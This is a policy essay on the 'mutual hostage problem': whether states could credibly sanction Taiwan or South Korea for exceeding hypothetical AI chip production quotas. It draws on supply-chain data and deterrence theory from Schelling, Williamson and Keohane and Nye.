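# The Mutual Hostage Problem in Sanctioning Taiwan and Other Dominant AI Chip Producers

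## Fab quotas and the places where AI chips are made

A fab is a factory that makes chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. A fab quota is an agreed ceiling on how many AI accelerators, or how much computing power, a fab or a country may produce in a given period. AI accelerators are chips designed for training and running AI models, such as the graphics processing units (GPUs) of the American company Nvidia. Some researchers who want governments to be able to slow or halt AI development have proposed fab quotas. They reason that advanced models need very large numbers of accelerators and that only a few fabs can make them.

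No fab quota exists, so any breach of one, and any punishment for it, is hypothetical. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements and finds caps on chip production in two.

Suppose that a group of states agreed on quotas and that one host state (a government with jurisdiction over fabs) let its factories exceed theirs. The other states would want to penalize it, and a trade sanction is an obvious option. But most leading-edge chips, those made with the most advanced processes in volume production, come from Taiwan. A sanction that stopped the chip trade with Taiwan would also cut off the supply of the states that imposed it, so Taiwan would have reason to doubt that they would do so. The size of this mutual hostage problem depends first on how much of an accelerator's production takes place in Taiwan.

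### From design to server

Nvidia's B300, a data-centre GPU whose production rose quickly in 2025, goes through five stages. Nvidia carries out only the first, design, which it does in the United States. *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), a dataset from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing supply, covers three other large designers, all American: AMD, Google and Amazon. Google and Amazon get help from specialist firms such as Broadcom and Marvell.

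The design then goes to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), a foundry, or contract chipmaker. TSMC builds the circuits on 12-inch wafers. Each wafer yields dozens of usable accelerator dies, the small rectangles of silicon that do the computing, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes a price of about $18,500 for a wafer of the B300's type. TSMC markets the process as 4 nm, though it belongs to the 5 nm family; these names label generations of manufacturing technology, not the size of every feature on the chip. According to a note accompanying a draft treaty on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book on AI risk by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, probably only two or three plants support the process family used for most AI chips. Those plants need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines to draw the finest patterns, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes them.

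The computing dies need fast memory beside them. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is made of stacked memory chips, and the B300 carries 288 gigabytes of it, about twice as much as Nvidia's earlier H200. By the end of 2025, HBM accounted for about two-thirds of the four American designers' spending on components. Only three companies make it: South Korea's SK hynix and Samsung, and the American company Micron. EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) puts their shares of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026 at 50% for SK hynix, 33% for Samsung and 18% for Micron (the total is 101%, presumably because of rounding). These shares are by company, regardless of where the plants are. Samsung may since have overtaken SK hynix. *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026), a Korean news report, cites estimates by the bank Bernstein of third-quarter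 HBM sales of $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK hynix. Bernstein worked from regional export statistics, so its estimates are rougher than company accounts.

Advanced packaging joins logic and memory. TSMC's main process, chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS), places logic dies and memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon wiring that allows far denser connections than conventional packaging. Virtually all high-end accelerators use CoWoS, according to Epoch AI. TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, but industry analysts put it at 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. Zeng (2026), of the market researcher IDC, reports that TSMC has raised its target to 125,000.

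TSMC's share of advanced packaging depends on what counts as a rival product. A mid-2025 forecast by DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade publication, put world capacity for 2026 at 1.3 million wafers and classed 28% of it as "CoWoS-like", leaving about 72% for TSMC's CoWoS. Other packaging firms, including Amkor and SJ Semiconductor, have been adding capacity. But Koopmanschap and Barten see no current alternative to TSMC for frontier accelerators at comparable scale or yield (the proportion of units that work).

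Taiwanese companies are also prominent in building the finished packages into servers. Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform, the successor to the B300's generation, relies on 150 supply-chain partners in Taiwan, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*. AMD's competing Helios system uses Wiwynn, Wistron and Inventec. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, named Hon Hai, Asustek and Wistron when he argued that no country could soon copy Taiwan's AI industry (Wang 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). A complete halt to trade with Taiwan would therefore interrupt fabrication, packaging and much of server assembly, and replacing only one of these would not restore the supply of working machines.

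### What the percentages measure

Published figures for Taiwan's or TSMC's dominance range from less than half to about 90%, mostly because they count different things. The highest is TSMC's share of world capacity for advanced logic chips, which process data rather than store it. This share includes TSMC's fabs outside Taiwan. Epoch AI warns that the usual 90% estimate may also include the older 7 nm process, and it uses a range of 85% to 95% for 5 nm and below.

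American designers depend almost entirely on TSMC for accelerator wafers, a narrower category. In Epoch AI's data, the leading accelerators from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon all use 3 nm or 5 nm dies made by TSMC. These data are again broken down by company, so they do not separate TSMC's production in Taiwan from its production in Arizona.

Figures for production located in Taiwan are older and lower. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwanese research firm says TSMC will maintain foundry lead* reports a 2022 figure from Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute, which counted processes below the 10 nm class. The market researcher TrendForce sets its threshold at 16/14 nm, several generations behind the B300. Van Gerven, in *Taiwan continues to dominate the leading edge*, reports the TrendForce share and a higher one for processes that use EUV machines. Evertiq's *Taiwan’s foundry capacity share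 projected to decline to 41%* dates the TrendForce data to 2023. Some widely quoted figures cover more than the leading edge. The share in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC rides AI wave to net nearly 70% of global foundry market* (2026) covers TSMC's sales of every kind of chip. Zeng's is lower because IDC's "Foundry 2.0" market also includes companies that manufacture chips of their own design.

| Share | Whose share | Of what | Period | Source |
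|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85–95% | TSMC | Capacity for logic at 5 nm and below | 2024–2025 | Epoch AI |
| 80% | Taiwan | Capacity for processes that use EUV | 2023 | van Gerven |
| 69% | Taiwan | Production of logic chips below the 10 nm class | 2022 | Tom's Hardware |
| 68% | Taiwan | Capacity at 16/14 nm and finer | 2023 | Evertiq |
| 69.9% | TSMC | Foundry revenue, all processes | 2025 | Focus Taiwan |
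| 46% | Taiwan | Foundry capacity, all processes | 2023 | Evertiq |
| 44% | TSMC | The broader "Foundry 2.0" market | 2026 (forecast) | Zeng |

The relevant figure for a cut-off aimed at Taiwan is the share of wafers at 5 nm and below made on the island. None of these figures measures that share directly, but it probably lies between the 80% for EUV processes and TSMC's roughly 90%, because Arizona still contributes little to TSMC's total.

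Taiwan is not the only producer of leading-edge chips if "leading edge" means the newest process on sale. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung both reached the market with 2 nm devices in the first quarter of 2026, when TSMC's first was still two quarters away. Those devices were processors for personal computers and phones, so they are weak evidence that either company could take over accelerator production in volume.

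### Arizona

TSMC's main leading-edge site outside Taiwan is in Phoenix, Arizona. Its first fab there has produced chips in volume on the N4 process since late 2024, with yields comparable to those in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional 100 billion investment in Arizona*. The B300 uses a process from the same family as N4, so a fab like this could make chips for accelerator designers.

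The fab's output is harder to establish. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026), citing Apple's announcement, reports that the fab is making more than 100 million chips for Apple in 2026. However, the number of chips is a poor guide to the number of wafers, because a small chip takes up far less silicon than an accelerator die. TSMC says only that the whole campus produces "tens of thousands" of wafers a month. Epoch AI's estimates imply that TSMC completed about 190,000 wafers a month in the 5 nm family at the end of 2025, so a fab that made 20,000 a month would equal roughly a tenth of that.

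The other Arizona fabs are not yet producing chips in volume. TSMC planned to start moving equipment into the second fab in the last quarter of 2026 (Chen, 2026, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*) and aims for volume production of 3 nm chips there in the second half of 2027. The third should follow by the end of the decade with 2 nm and more advanced processes. The company broke ground on a fifth on December 4, 2026, but gave no production date. According to *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (Coglianese, 2026), the whole plan totals $265 billion and 12 fabrication and packaging plants, including existing ones. When the announced fabs are complete, Arizona should hold about 30% of TSMC's capacity for 2 nm and more advanced chips.

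Packaging in Arizona lags behind wafer production. TSMC began early construction of its first packaging plant there in 2026 and wants to offer CoWoS packaging before 2029, according to Orion's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix*. Until then, accelerator dies from Phoenix that need CoWoS must go to TSMC's lines in Taiwan, so making wafers in Arizona does not yet give the United States an independent supply.

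Forecasts of the American share of chip manufacturing differ widely. President Donald Trump has said he expects it to reach 50% by the end of his term in 2029. TrendForce expected the American share of capacity at 16/14 nm and finer to rise from 12% to 17% by 2027, and the Industrial Technology Research Institute projects that the United States will have 28% of leading-edge manufacturing by 2032. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, the Arizona plants are unlikely to make a meaningful difference soon enough to matter in the AI competition with China, given shortages of labour and water. The construction dates alone suggest that the United States would still depend on Taiwan if the island were sanctioned in the next two or three years.

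### Other states with a hold on the chain

Taiwan is the central case, but a fab quota would also have to bind South Korea, or at least rely on its cooperation. SK hynix and Samsung together took more than 80% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and an accelerator cannot work without its memory. A sanction that stopped Korean memory exports would therefore hurt accelerator buyers much as one on Taiwanese wafers would. It would also come during a shortage. In May 2026, Epoch AI described all three HBM makers as effectively sold out and expected the bottleneck to last through 2027.

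The Netherlands makes no leading-edge accelerators, but every fab that makes them depends on ASML's machines. The United States controls the design stage and has a growing share of fabrication. Both countries could impose sanctions, and both control things that TSMC needs. Cutting off what they supply would take longer to have an effect than cutting off Taiwan's chips. A fab that doesn't receive a lithography machine can make fewer chips in later years, whereas data centres are short as soon as a shipment of finished accelerators fails to arrive.

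### How a quota would work, and how states would punish a breach

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes production quotas as one part of a "pause button" for AI. Governments would first define a high-performance AI chip by its computing density, memory bandwidth or score on a standard benchmark. Countries or blocs such as the United States, the European Union, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan would then allocate quotas to their own manufacturers and coordinate the totals through an international agreement or a "Chip Producers Alliance". Governments could raise or lower the quotas as risks, demand and stockpiles changed. The proposal is modeled on the US Drug Enforcement Administration's annual quotas for controlled substances and on OPEC's oil quotas.

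A chipmaker would need a licence to produce above set thresholds. It would record each batch of wafers in a tamper-proof digital ledger. National regulators, helped by international inspectors, would compare the entries with factory output and shipping data. The small number of plants makes this checking easier, which is an argument for keeping production concentrated.

Al Ramiah and colleagues do not assume that the political will for any of this exists. Not all supporters of AI treaties want a cap. The draft treaty on If Anyone Builds It would let production continue under monitoring, because the chips have valuable uses outside AI research. Its notes describe a complete ban on new AI chips as a fallback in case monitoring fails.

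For a firm that exceeds its quota or falsifies its data, Al Ramiah and colleagues list these penalties:

- suspension or loss of its production licence
- fines or other civil penalties
- a blacklist that denies it inputs such as lithography tools, rare earth elements or design software
- exclusion from public contracts or from regulated markets

For violations that inspectors uncover, they add export bans, plant shutdowns and disconnection from global supply chains.

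Only some of these penalties would leave other buyers' supply intact. A fine takes money from the firm while its fabs keep running. Exclusion from public contracts mainly reduces its sales, although the governments that exclude it would have to find chips elsewhere. A lost licence or a shutdown stops production for customers everywhere, unless regulators can confine it to the excess accelerators, which is difficult where accelerators share production lines with other chips. An export ban keeps the chips in the host state and deprives foreign buyers. Disconnection from supply chains does the same and also cuts off the fab's materials. Exclusion from a regulated market deprives the buyers in that market. Denying inputs works more slowly, because installed machines can run until they need parts or servicing or run out of materials, but after that output falls for everyone.

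The choice of penalties narrows further if the host state tolerates the breach. Licences, fines and shutdowns are mostly for the host's own regulators to impose, and they would be unwilling. Other governments could fine a chipmaker's subsidiaries on their own territory or refuse it public contracts. To impose heavier penalties, they would have to withhold inputs, close their markets or cut trade links. Each of these would eventually reduce their own supply of chips, which would give Taiwan reason to doubt the threat.

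## Why the threat of a cut-off is hard to believe

Any sanction has a sender, the state or coalition that imposes it, and a target, the state or firm that the sender wants to hurt. A cut-off is a sanction that stops the chip trade between the host state and the senders, whichever side's rules stop it. The case against using one to enforce a fab quota has four premises:

1. A quota deters cheating only if the host state expects a penalty larger than its gain from cheating.
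2. The penalties that are large enough would stop chip exports.
3. Stopping chip exports would cost the senders more than they could expect to gain.
4. The host state knows this.

If all four hold, the threat of a cut-off deters little. Even if a cut-off would be ruinous for Taiwan, its government could ignore the threat if it were confident that nobody would carry it out.

### Threats and hostages

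Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, distinguished threats that only announce what someone would want to do anyway from threats of mutual harm. A driver who threatens to bump a car that won't give way, or a union that threatens a costly strike over a few cents an hour, would rather not carry out the threat. Such threats are still tempting because, if they work, they don't have to be carried out. If they fail, the threatener must either back down or accept damage that no longer serves its original purpose.

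In Schelling's view, a deterrent threat is too large only when its size makes people doubt it, however out of proportion it is to the offence. Jailing people for overtime parking would be expensive, but if drivers believed the threat, nobody would have to go to jail.

In this literature, a hostage is anything that one party values and another can keep or destroy if the first breaks a promise. Rulers once exchanged people for this purpose. Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, applied the idea to trade between firms. He distinguished credible commitments, which support exchange, from credible threats, which belong to rivalry, and observed that both appear mainly alongside irreversible, specialized investments.

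A buyer's bond is a simple example of a hostage. In Williamson (1985), *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, a supplier builds a plant that is useful for only one product. In return for a lower price, the buyer posts a bond equal to the money the supplier could not recover if the buyer cancelled. The buyer loses the bond if it cancels, so it cancels only when the goods are worth less to it than the remaining cost of making them. According to Raub (2009), *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, such a bond works only if it is worth more to the party that posts it than that party would gain by cheating.

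The chip trade gives both sides something like a hostage, although neither posted a bond. Taiwan's chipmakers need foreign customers, and those customers need Taiwan's fabs. Either side can hurt the other by stopping the trade, but it would also hurt itself, whereas a supplier that keeps a forfeited bond gains from it.

A hostage gives little protection if its holder would rather not harm it. Friedman's *The Hostage Problem* describes how King Stephen of England held the young William Marshal as security for the conduct of the boy's father, John, who double-crossed Stephen anyway. By then Stephen had come to like William and had nothing to gain by killing him. Friedman suggests that John might have hesitated if Stephen had been the sort of man who would carry out the threat regardless. Taiwan could expect states that depend on its chips to be similarly reluctant to carry out a threat against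 it.

### Two conditions and a worked example

Two conditions make the argument more precise. The host has reason to keep to its quota (the deterrence condition) if:

*probability of detection × probability that the senders carry out the threat × host's loss > host's gain from cheating*

The senders have reason to carry out the threat (the credibility condition) if:

*probability that the sanction restores compliance × value of compliance to the senders > sender cost*

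Sender cost is the loss that a sanction causes to the states that impose it. The probability that the senders carry out the threat is the host's own estimate, made before it decides whether to cheat. The two conditions are linked because a host that can see that the senders would lose by acting will put that probability close to zero. Neither condition compares the host's loss with the senders' loss. Slantchev's lecture notes, *National Security Strategy* (2014), show that a threat can work even if carrying it out would hurt the sender more than the target.

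The figures below are illustrative, not estimates of real losses, and amounts of money are in billions of dollars. The host gains 10 by cheating, inspectors have a 50% chance of detecting it, and restored compliance is worth 400 to the senders.

| | Full cut-off | Partial sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Host's loss | 200 | 40 |
| Sender cost | 300 | 30 |
| Chance of restoring compliance | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Expected benefit to the senders | 120 | 80 |
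| Host's expected penalty if the senders are certain to act | 100 | 20 |
| Probability of use above which the sanction deters | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The full cut-off has an expected benefit of 0.3 × 400 = 120 and a cost of 300. Senders would expect to be 180 worse off if they went ahead, so the threat is not credible. It would still deter a host that was unsure of this and put the probability of use above 0.1. At 0.1, the host's expected penalty for cheating is 0.5 × 0.1 × 200 = 10, which equals its gain.

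The partial sanction has an expected benefit of 80 and costs 30, so the host can expect the senders to use it. The host's expected penalty is then 0.5 × 40 = 20, twice the gain from cheating. In this example the partial sanction is credible and sufficient, although it is not yet clear whether governments could design one like it for chips.

States that rely on partial sanctions need better monitoring than states that can credibly threaten a full cut-off, because a partial sanction is a smaller penalty. The partial sanction would no longer deter if the chance of detection fell below 0.25 or the gain from cheating rose above 20. A full cut-off that the host regarded as certain would deter even if inspectors caught only slightly more than one breach in twenty.

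The arithmetic also assumes that both sides care only about average outcomes. A host government that especially feared a ruinous loss would hold back even if a cut-off were less likely.

### Objections to the premises

A state may keep an agreement even if it does not expect the penalty for breaking it to exceed the gain. Taiwan's government might fear uncontrolled AI development, or value other states' restraint more than extra chip sales. Schelling observed that many agreements hold only because cheating would destroy trust, and with it the chance of later agreements worth more than the immediate gain. If a breach by Taiwan led other states to abandon their own quotas, Taiwan would lose whatever it had hoped to get from the agreement.

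The senders could also pay for compliance by offering the host a fee for each quota period and withholding it if inspectors found a breach. In the example, a host that cheats gains 10 and still has an even chance of collecting the fee, so the fee would have to exceed 20, which is far less than the 400 that compliance is worth. The drawback, as Slantchev explains, is that a promise costs money when it works, whereas a threat costs money only when it fails. The senders would have to pay in every period, and the fee would rise with the profit on accelerators.

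A large penalty also need not stop chip exports. The host could deposit a bond with a neutral third party when it joined the agreement and forfeit it for a breach. Forfeiting the bond would not reduce anyone's chip supply. If a breach had a 50% chance of being detected, Raub's condition would require a bond of more than 20.

Williamson pointed out that whoever receives the money from such a bond when it is forfeited has a reason to contrive a breach. The ideal hostage is therefore one that its giver values but its holder does not. In his example, a king who loves his two daughters equally and must give one as a hostage should offer the ugly one. For a quota, the equivalent would be to send forfeited money somewhere that benefits none of the sanctioning states. But Taiwan would have to accept the bond in advance, and it is in a good position to refuse because everyone needs its chips.

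The senders could also impose a loss on the host before running short of chips themselves, by withholding inputs that TSMC cannot make. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) lists some of these: ASML's lithography machines, which contain German light sources and optics; design software, most of it American; and specialty chemicals from Japan. Withholding such inputs reduces output only slowly, so the host would have some time to return to compliance. If it did not, the senders would still run short of chips, so this method mainly delays the harm to them.

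The premise about sender cost depends on how much the senders value compliance. In the example, the full cut-off becomes worthwhile if compliance is worth more than 1,000 or if the chance of success exceeds 0.75. The cost might also be lower than the value of the lost trade. Governments that had agreed to cap accelerators would presumably be less concerned about losing some of them than they would be now, though they would still miss the chips for phones, cars and ordinary servers.

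Treating the senders as a single actor makes a cut-off look easier than it would be. A cut-off could be worthwhile for a coalition as a whole and still be too damaging for the member with the most data centres. Any member that kept buying chips would avoid the shortage while the others bore it.

The last premise, that the host knows the senders would lose by acting, is the hardest to defend in full. Taiwan can see how many chips other countries buy, but not how much their leaders would sacrifice to preserve the agreement. In *The strategy of conflict*, Schelling considers the trip wire, a small force whose defeat would draw its country into a war. He criticizes the idea that a trip wire either works or doesn't, arguing that an enemy's expectations cover a range of probabilities.

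The same applies to a cut-off. Suppose the host sees a 15% chance that the senders value compliance at more than 1,000, in which case it expects a cut-off. Its expected penalty is 0.5 × 0.15 × 200 = 15, more than the 10 it gains by cheating, so the threat can deter the host even if the host doubts it.

However, a host that doubts the threat can test it at little risk. It could exceed its quota by 2%, wait for a response, and then try 4%. Schelling warned that someone who can break a rule in small steps may never do anything dramatic enough to prompt a single large punishment. Slantchev calls this salami tactics. Each time the senders let a small breach pass, the host can lower its estimate of the chance of a cut-off. In the example, that estimate only has to fall to 0.1 for the threat to lose its effect.

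### Nuclear deterrence, oversized firms and the silicon shield

Nuclear deterrence also rests on mutual vulnerability. In *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, Schelling (1960) compared a standoff between two retaliatory forces to an exchange of hostages, because each side can inflict terrible damage on the other's civilians. But a nuclear attacker suffers mainly because its victim strikes back, whereas states that cut off Taiwan's chips would suffer even if Taiwan did nothing.

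Mutual vulnerability helps keep the peace between nuclear powers because it discourages both sides from attacking, but under a fab quota it protects a state that cheats, because it discourages the sanctioning states from punishing the breach. A closer nuclear parallel is the threat of massive retaliation against a small encroachment, which Schelling listed in 1956 among the threats that nobody would want to carry out. Unlike a large nuclear strike, though, a cut-off gives both sides opportunities to settle, because its costs build up over time and governments can lift it after a week.

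Regulators face a similar difficulty within one country when a bank is so large that its failure would damage the whole economy, and they may hesitate to impose a penalty that could make it fail. But a regulator has legal authority over the bank, so it can replace the managers or take part of the profits while customers continue to use their accounts. Foreign governments have no such authority over fabs in Taiwan, so they could not use these penalties if Taiwan's government tolerated or ordered a breach.

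The silicon shield argument also rests on dependence on Taiwanese chips, but it concerns an attack on the island. According to an analysis by Defense Priorities, an American think tank, Taiwan's leaders believe that Chinese and American reliance on its semiconductors deters a Chinese invasion and assures American protection. Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, describes the shield as an effort to make the chips so indispensable that Washington has to defend the island. He objects that the United States should not go to war over TSMC's plants.

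Pham and Scholten accept that the supply chain deters war but disagree with the usual account of how. They think the deterrent comes from the whole network of foreign suppliers, without which captured fabs would be useless. If TSMC could make its chips entirely from Taiwanese inputs, China would have a reason to seize the fabs and run them. They call the supplier network a "silicon testudo", after the Roman formation of interlocking shields.

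The silicon shield could fail to deter Beijing while the mutual hostage problem remained, because invading Taiwan and imposing a trade sanction are different decisions made by different governments. The main argument against the shield is still relevant to quotas. Defense Priorities considers the shield a weak deterrent because China may accept enormous economic losses if it believes it would otherwise lose the chance of unification. Governments that saw a breach of an AI agreement as a comparable threat might also accept the loss of Taiwan's chips.

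### Reputation and binding commitments

The senders could try to make the threat of a cut-off believable by staking their reputation on it. A state that expects many later disputes may carry out a threat at a loss today so that others believe its later threats. In the example, the senders would lose 180 by imposing the full cut-off, so they would need to expect a reputation for enforcement to be worth more than 180.

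Slantchev sets three requirements for this to work: the parties must care enough about the future, expect to deal with each other for a long time, and be able to carry a reputation earned in one area over to related ones. He considers all three hard to meet. A fab quota is harder still because so few states host leading-edge production. Punishing Taiwan might deter South Korea, but there would be few other hosts to deter. Most of the benefit would have to come from Taiwan's own later conduct or from other parts of an AI agreement, such as limits on training.

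Senders need less of a reputation for carrying out threats at first if the penalties are small and repeated. In Schelling's example, ending all foreign aid may be so painful for both governments that the recipient doesn't take the threat seriously. A small reduction for each small misuse of funds is easier to believe, and a few reductions make the next one more plausible. For a quota, the senders could attach a fixed penalty to each percentage point of excess production. This would also counter salami tactics, since no breach would be too small to punish, but governments would need penalties they can divide as finely as the breaches.

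A sender can also give up its freedom to back down. It might pass a law that imposes sanctions automatically once inspectors report a breach, or give the decision to a body that does not bear the cost of the sanctions. There is a precedent in trade policy, where many countries impose countervailing duties under standing procedures when another country subsidizes its exports. Slantchev illustrates the advantage with a crisis in which two players can each escalate or hold back. A player who remains free to hold back has an expected payoff of −0.2. If that player visibly gives up this option, the opponent yields and the player's payoff rises to 1. But if both players commit to escalating, each gets −5.

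Governments would find such a commitment hard to keep. Schelling pointed out that once a threat has failed to deter, both sides want a way out of it. A legislature could repeal the sanctions law, and chip buyers would lobby for repeal as soon as a cut-off seemed likely. If the law let officials decide what counted as a serious breach, the host could expect them to be lenient, because a finding against the host would also hurt their own country. Schelling therefore recommended leaving as little room as possible for judgment. A quota suits this in one respect, because inspectors could compare a count of wafers or accelerators with a fixed number. But a rule without discretion would also punish honest counting errors, and a mistaken cut-off would be very expensive.

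Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, uses political scientist James Fearon's distinction between tying one's hands and sinking costs. A government ties its hands by passing an automatic sanctions law, and sinks costs by spending heavily before any dispute begins, which shows that it takes enforcement seriously. For example, the senders could stockpile chips. If this reduced the cost of a full cut-off in the example from 300 to below 120, the threat would become credible without relying on reputation. The stockpile would need careful supervision, because its owner could use the accelerators to train advanced models if the agreement collapsed, and other parties could see it as preparation for that.

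A sender unwilling to commit to a definite cut-off could instead create a risk of one, perhaps by starting a trade dispute that might escalate beyond its control. Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance. Such a threat may add little, judging by Slantchev's numerical model, in which a defender must decide whether to resist a challenge without knowing how determined the challenger is. If resisting means certain war, the defender gives in once it thinks the challenger is more than 80% likely to be determined. If resisting brings only a risk of war, that threshold rises to about 83%. The increase is small because the risk must be at least 80% to make a less determined challenger back down. Different payoffs would change these figures, but the risk would still have to be large enough to frighten the host and small enough for the senders to accept.

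### Whether alarmed leaders would enforce a quota

Governments would probably not adopt fab quotas unless they were much more worried about AI than they are now. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) concedes that leaders might be unwilling to commit to enforcement, especially by military force. But he argues that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI development would probably also be worried enough to act against violators. His argument concerns an agreement that would limit the training of advanced models and track chip production, but it applies equally to a quota.

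One objection is that a cut-off might not cost the senders more than they could expect to gain. Barnett takes seriously the possibility that advanced AI could cause human extinction, and a government that shared this fear might accept a loss of $300 billion. In the example, that government would have to value compliance at more than 1,000 instead of 400. A state that had already given up profitable AI projects would have shown that it was willing to give up money for safety. Taiwan would then have good reason to raise its estimate of the chance of a cut-off, which needs only to exceed 0.1.

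Still, a government willing to bear the cost of restraint may not be willing to bear the additional cost of a cut-off. It might give up $100 billion of AI revenue for an agreement but refuse to lose another $300 billion to enforce it. Alarm alone also does not make a sanction more likely to restore compliance. If the sanction is unlikely to work, the senders could suffer the shortage and still fail to stop the breach.

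Even very alarmed leaders would prefer a cheaper sanction if they had one. Suppose compliance is worth 1,200. The full cut-off would yield a net benefit of 0.3 × 1,200 − 300 = 60, and the partial sanction 0.2 × 1,200 − 30 = 210. In this example, the full cut-off is the better choice only when compliance is worth more than 2,700. Leaders might begin with the partial sanction and turn to a cut-off if it failed. That sequence of threats would be more believable, but it would also give the host time to see how the first sanction went before risking the second.

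The size of the breach also matters. Leaders who would accept a severe shortage to prevent a secret programme to build dangerous AI might not accept one because a fab had made 3% too many accelerators. Correcting a small excess is worth less to the senders than preserving the whole agreement, unless they expect that excess to lead to larger ones. Barnett's argument is therefore strongest for a breach that threatens the whole agreement.

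The leaders' alarm would also have to last. Barnett himself expects societies to become more dependent on AI, which would make further restraint more disruptive and could turn the public against it. His proposed agreement would let people keep using existing models, partly to limit that disruption, so the senders' economies would still need working data centres and replacement chips when a dispute arose. By then, the leaders who signed the agreement might have left office.

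Finally, governments would not all be equally alarmed. If Taiwan's leaders shared the fear, they would be less likely to cheat. Some senders might have joined the quota under pressure from allies or in return for concessions elsewhere. A cut-off would need the largest chip buyers, above all the United States, to take part. A strongly committed government that bought few accelerators could do little to make up for their absence.

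## Asymmetric interdependence: which side would lose more

Taiwan would probably lose a much larger share of its output from a complete break in trade than the United States would, since the US economy is more than 20 times as large. Political scientists call a relationship asymmetric interdependence when both sides would lose from a break but one would lose more. Many theorists regard the side that would lose less as more powerful. If they are right, countries sanctioning Taiwan may have more leverage over it than the mutual hostage problem suggests.

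### Power from the ability to stop trade

The idea goes back to the economist Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), which studied how Nazi Germany gained leverage over its neighbours. Hirschman rejected the view that trade is politically harmless because both sides choose it. As *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) explains, he argued that both sides can benefit without benefiting equally. Germany made itself the only buyer of southeastern European countries' farm produce and the only supplier of their industrial goods, according to *Economic Power in International Trade* (Bhattathiripad and Veetil, 2026). Germany could replace any one of these countries because it traded with several, but none of them could replace Germany.

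Hirschman tied this kind of power to ordinary trade theory, since what a country gains from trade is also what it would lose if the trade stopped. The amount spent on chips is therefore a poor guide to how much each side would lose from a cut-off. A cloud company that pays $40,000 for an accelerator and would have paid $70,000 loses $30,000 of benefit if it can't get one, while a chipmaker loses only its profit if it can use the same production line for another customer.

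### Sensitivity and vulnerability

*Interdependence in World Politics*, the opening chapter of a book by Keohane and Nye first published in 1977, distinguishes sensitivity from vulnerability. Sensitivity is the loss a country suffers before it can change its policies in response to a disruption, and vulnerability is the loss that remains after it has adjusted. Two countries that each import 35% of their oil may be equally sensitive to a rise in its price, but if only one of them can switch to domestic energy at moderate cost, the other is more vulnerable. The United States imported about 85% of its bauxite, the ore of aluminium, but Keohane and Nye pointed out that this figure was a poor measure of its vulnerability without an estimate of what substitutes would cost.

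Keohane and Nye considered vulnerability a better guide to power than short-term exposure. A government that exploits another country's short-term exposure will probably fail if that country can adjust cheaply.

Japan's controls on chip materials for South Korea illustrate the difference. In July 2019, during a dispute over compensation for wartime forced labour, Japan began to require individual export licences for three materials, citing security concerns. The materials were hydrogen fluoride, which chipmakers use for etching and cleaning; photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings used to print circuit patterns; and fluorinated polyimide, used in flexible displays. South Korea bought about nine-tenths of its photoresists and fluorinated polyimide from Japan and a little under half of its hydrogen fluoride. Its chipmakers had limited stocks, so the country was highly sensitive to the controls.

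South Korea turned out to be less vulnerable, at least in hydrogen fluoride. Korean companies expanded domestic production and found other suppliers, and imports of hydrogen fluoride from Japan fell by more than half. The most advanced photoresists were harder to replace. Chip production continued throughout the controls, which Japan lifted in March 2023. But Japan had kept granting licences, so the episode does not show how South Korea would have coped with a complete cut-off.

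In a chip cut-off, the senders would put themselves in South Korea's position. They would run short as soon as shipments stopped, and their vulnerability would depend on how quickly they could replace Taiwan's fabs and packaging lines, which would take far longer than expanding a chemical plant. Taiwan would also lose revenue immediately, and it might never win back customers that eventually built their own capacity. The balance would therefore shift towards the senders over time, if their governments could first withstand several years of shortage.

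Baldwin (1980), in *Interdependence and power*, objected to calling sensitivity a form of dependence. He argued that people writing about world affairs had for centuries used "dependence" to mean a relationship that would be damaging to break. Someone with only one drugstore within fifty miles depends on it, while someone within walking distance of ten doesn't depend on any one of them. He also wanted writers to specify who depends on whom, and for what. The United States depends on Taiwan for leading-edge wafers and packaging, and Taiwan depends on the United States for customers and design software. A single overall measure of dependence would hide which of these a particular sanction would interrupt.

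Baldwin retold a story by Norman Angell about two men in a leaky boat, one rowing and the other bailing. The rower threatens to throw the bailer overboard if he doesn't work harder, and the bailer replies that the rower would then drown too. Angell concluded that force becomes less effective as interdependence grows. Both men would lose everything, so neither has an advantage. The theory of asymmetric interdependence concerns relationships in which one side would lose less than the other if the relationship ended.

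### From dependence to influence

*Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence* (Wagner, 1988) uses bargaining theory to show that the less dependent state does not necessarily gain political influence. Trading states already bargain over how to divide the gains from trade, and the state that needs the trade less may get better terms. If it also wants a political concession, it has to offer some of its economic gains in return. The two sides will make this exchange only if it leaves both better off than bargaining over the economic gains alone, and whether it does so doesn't depend on which side needs the trade more.

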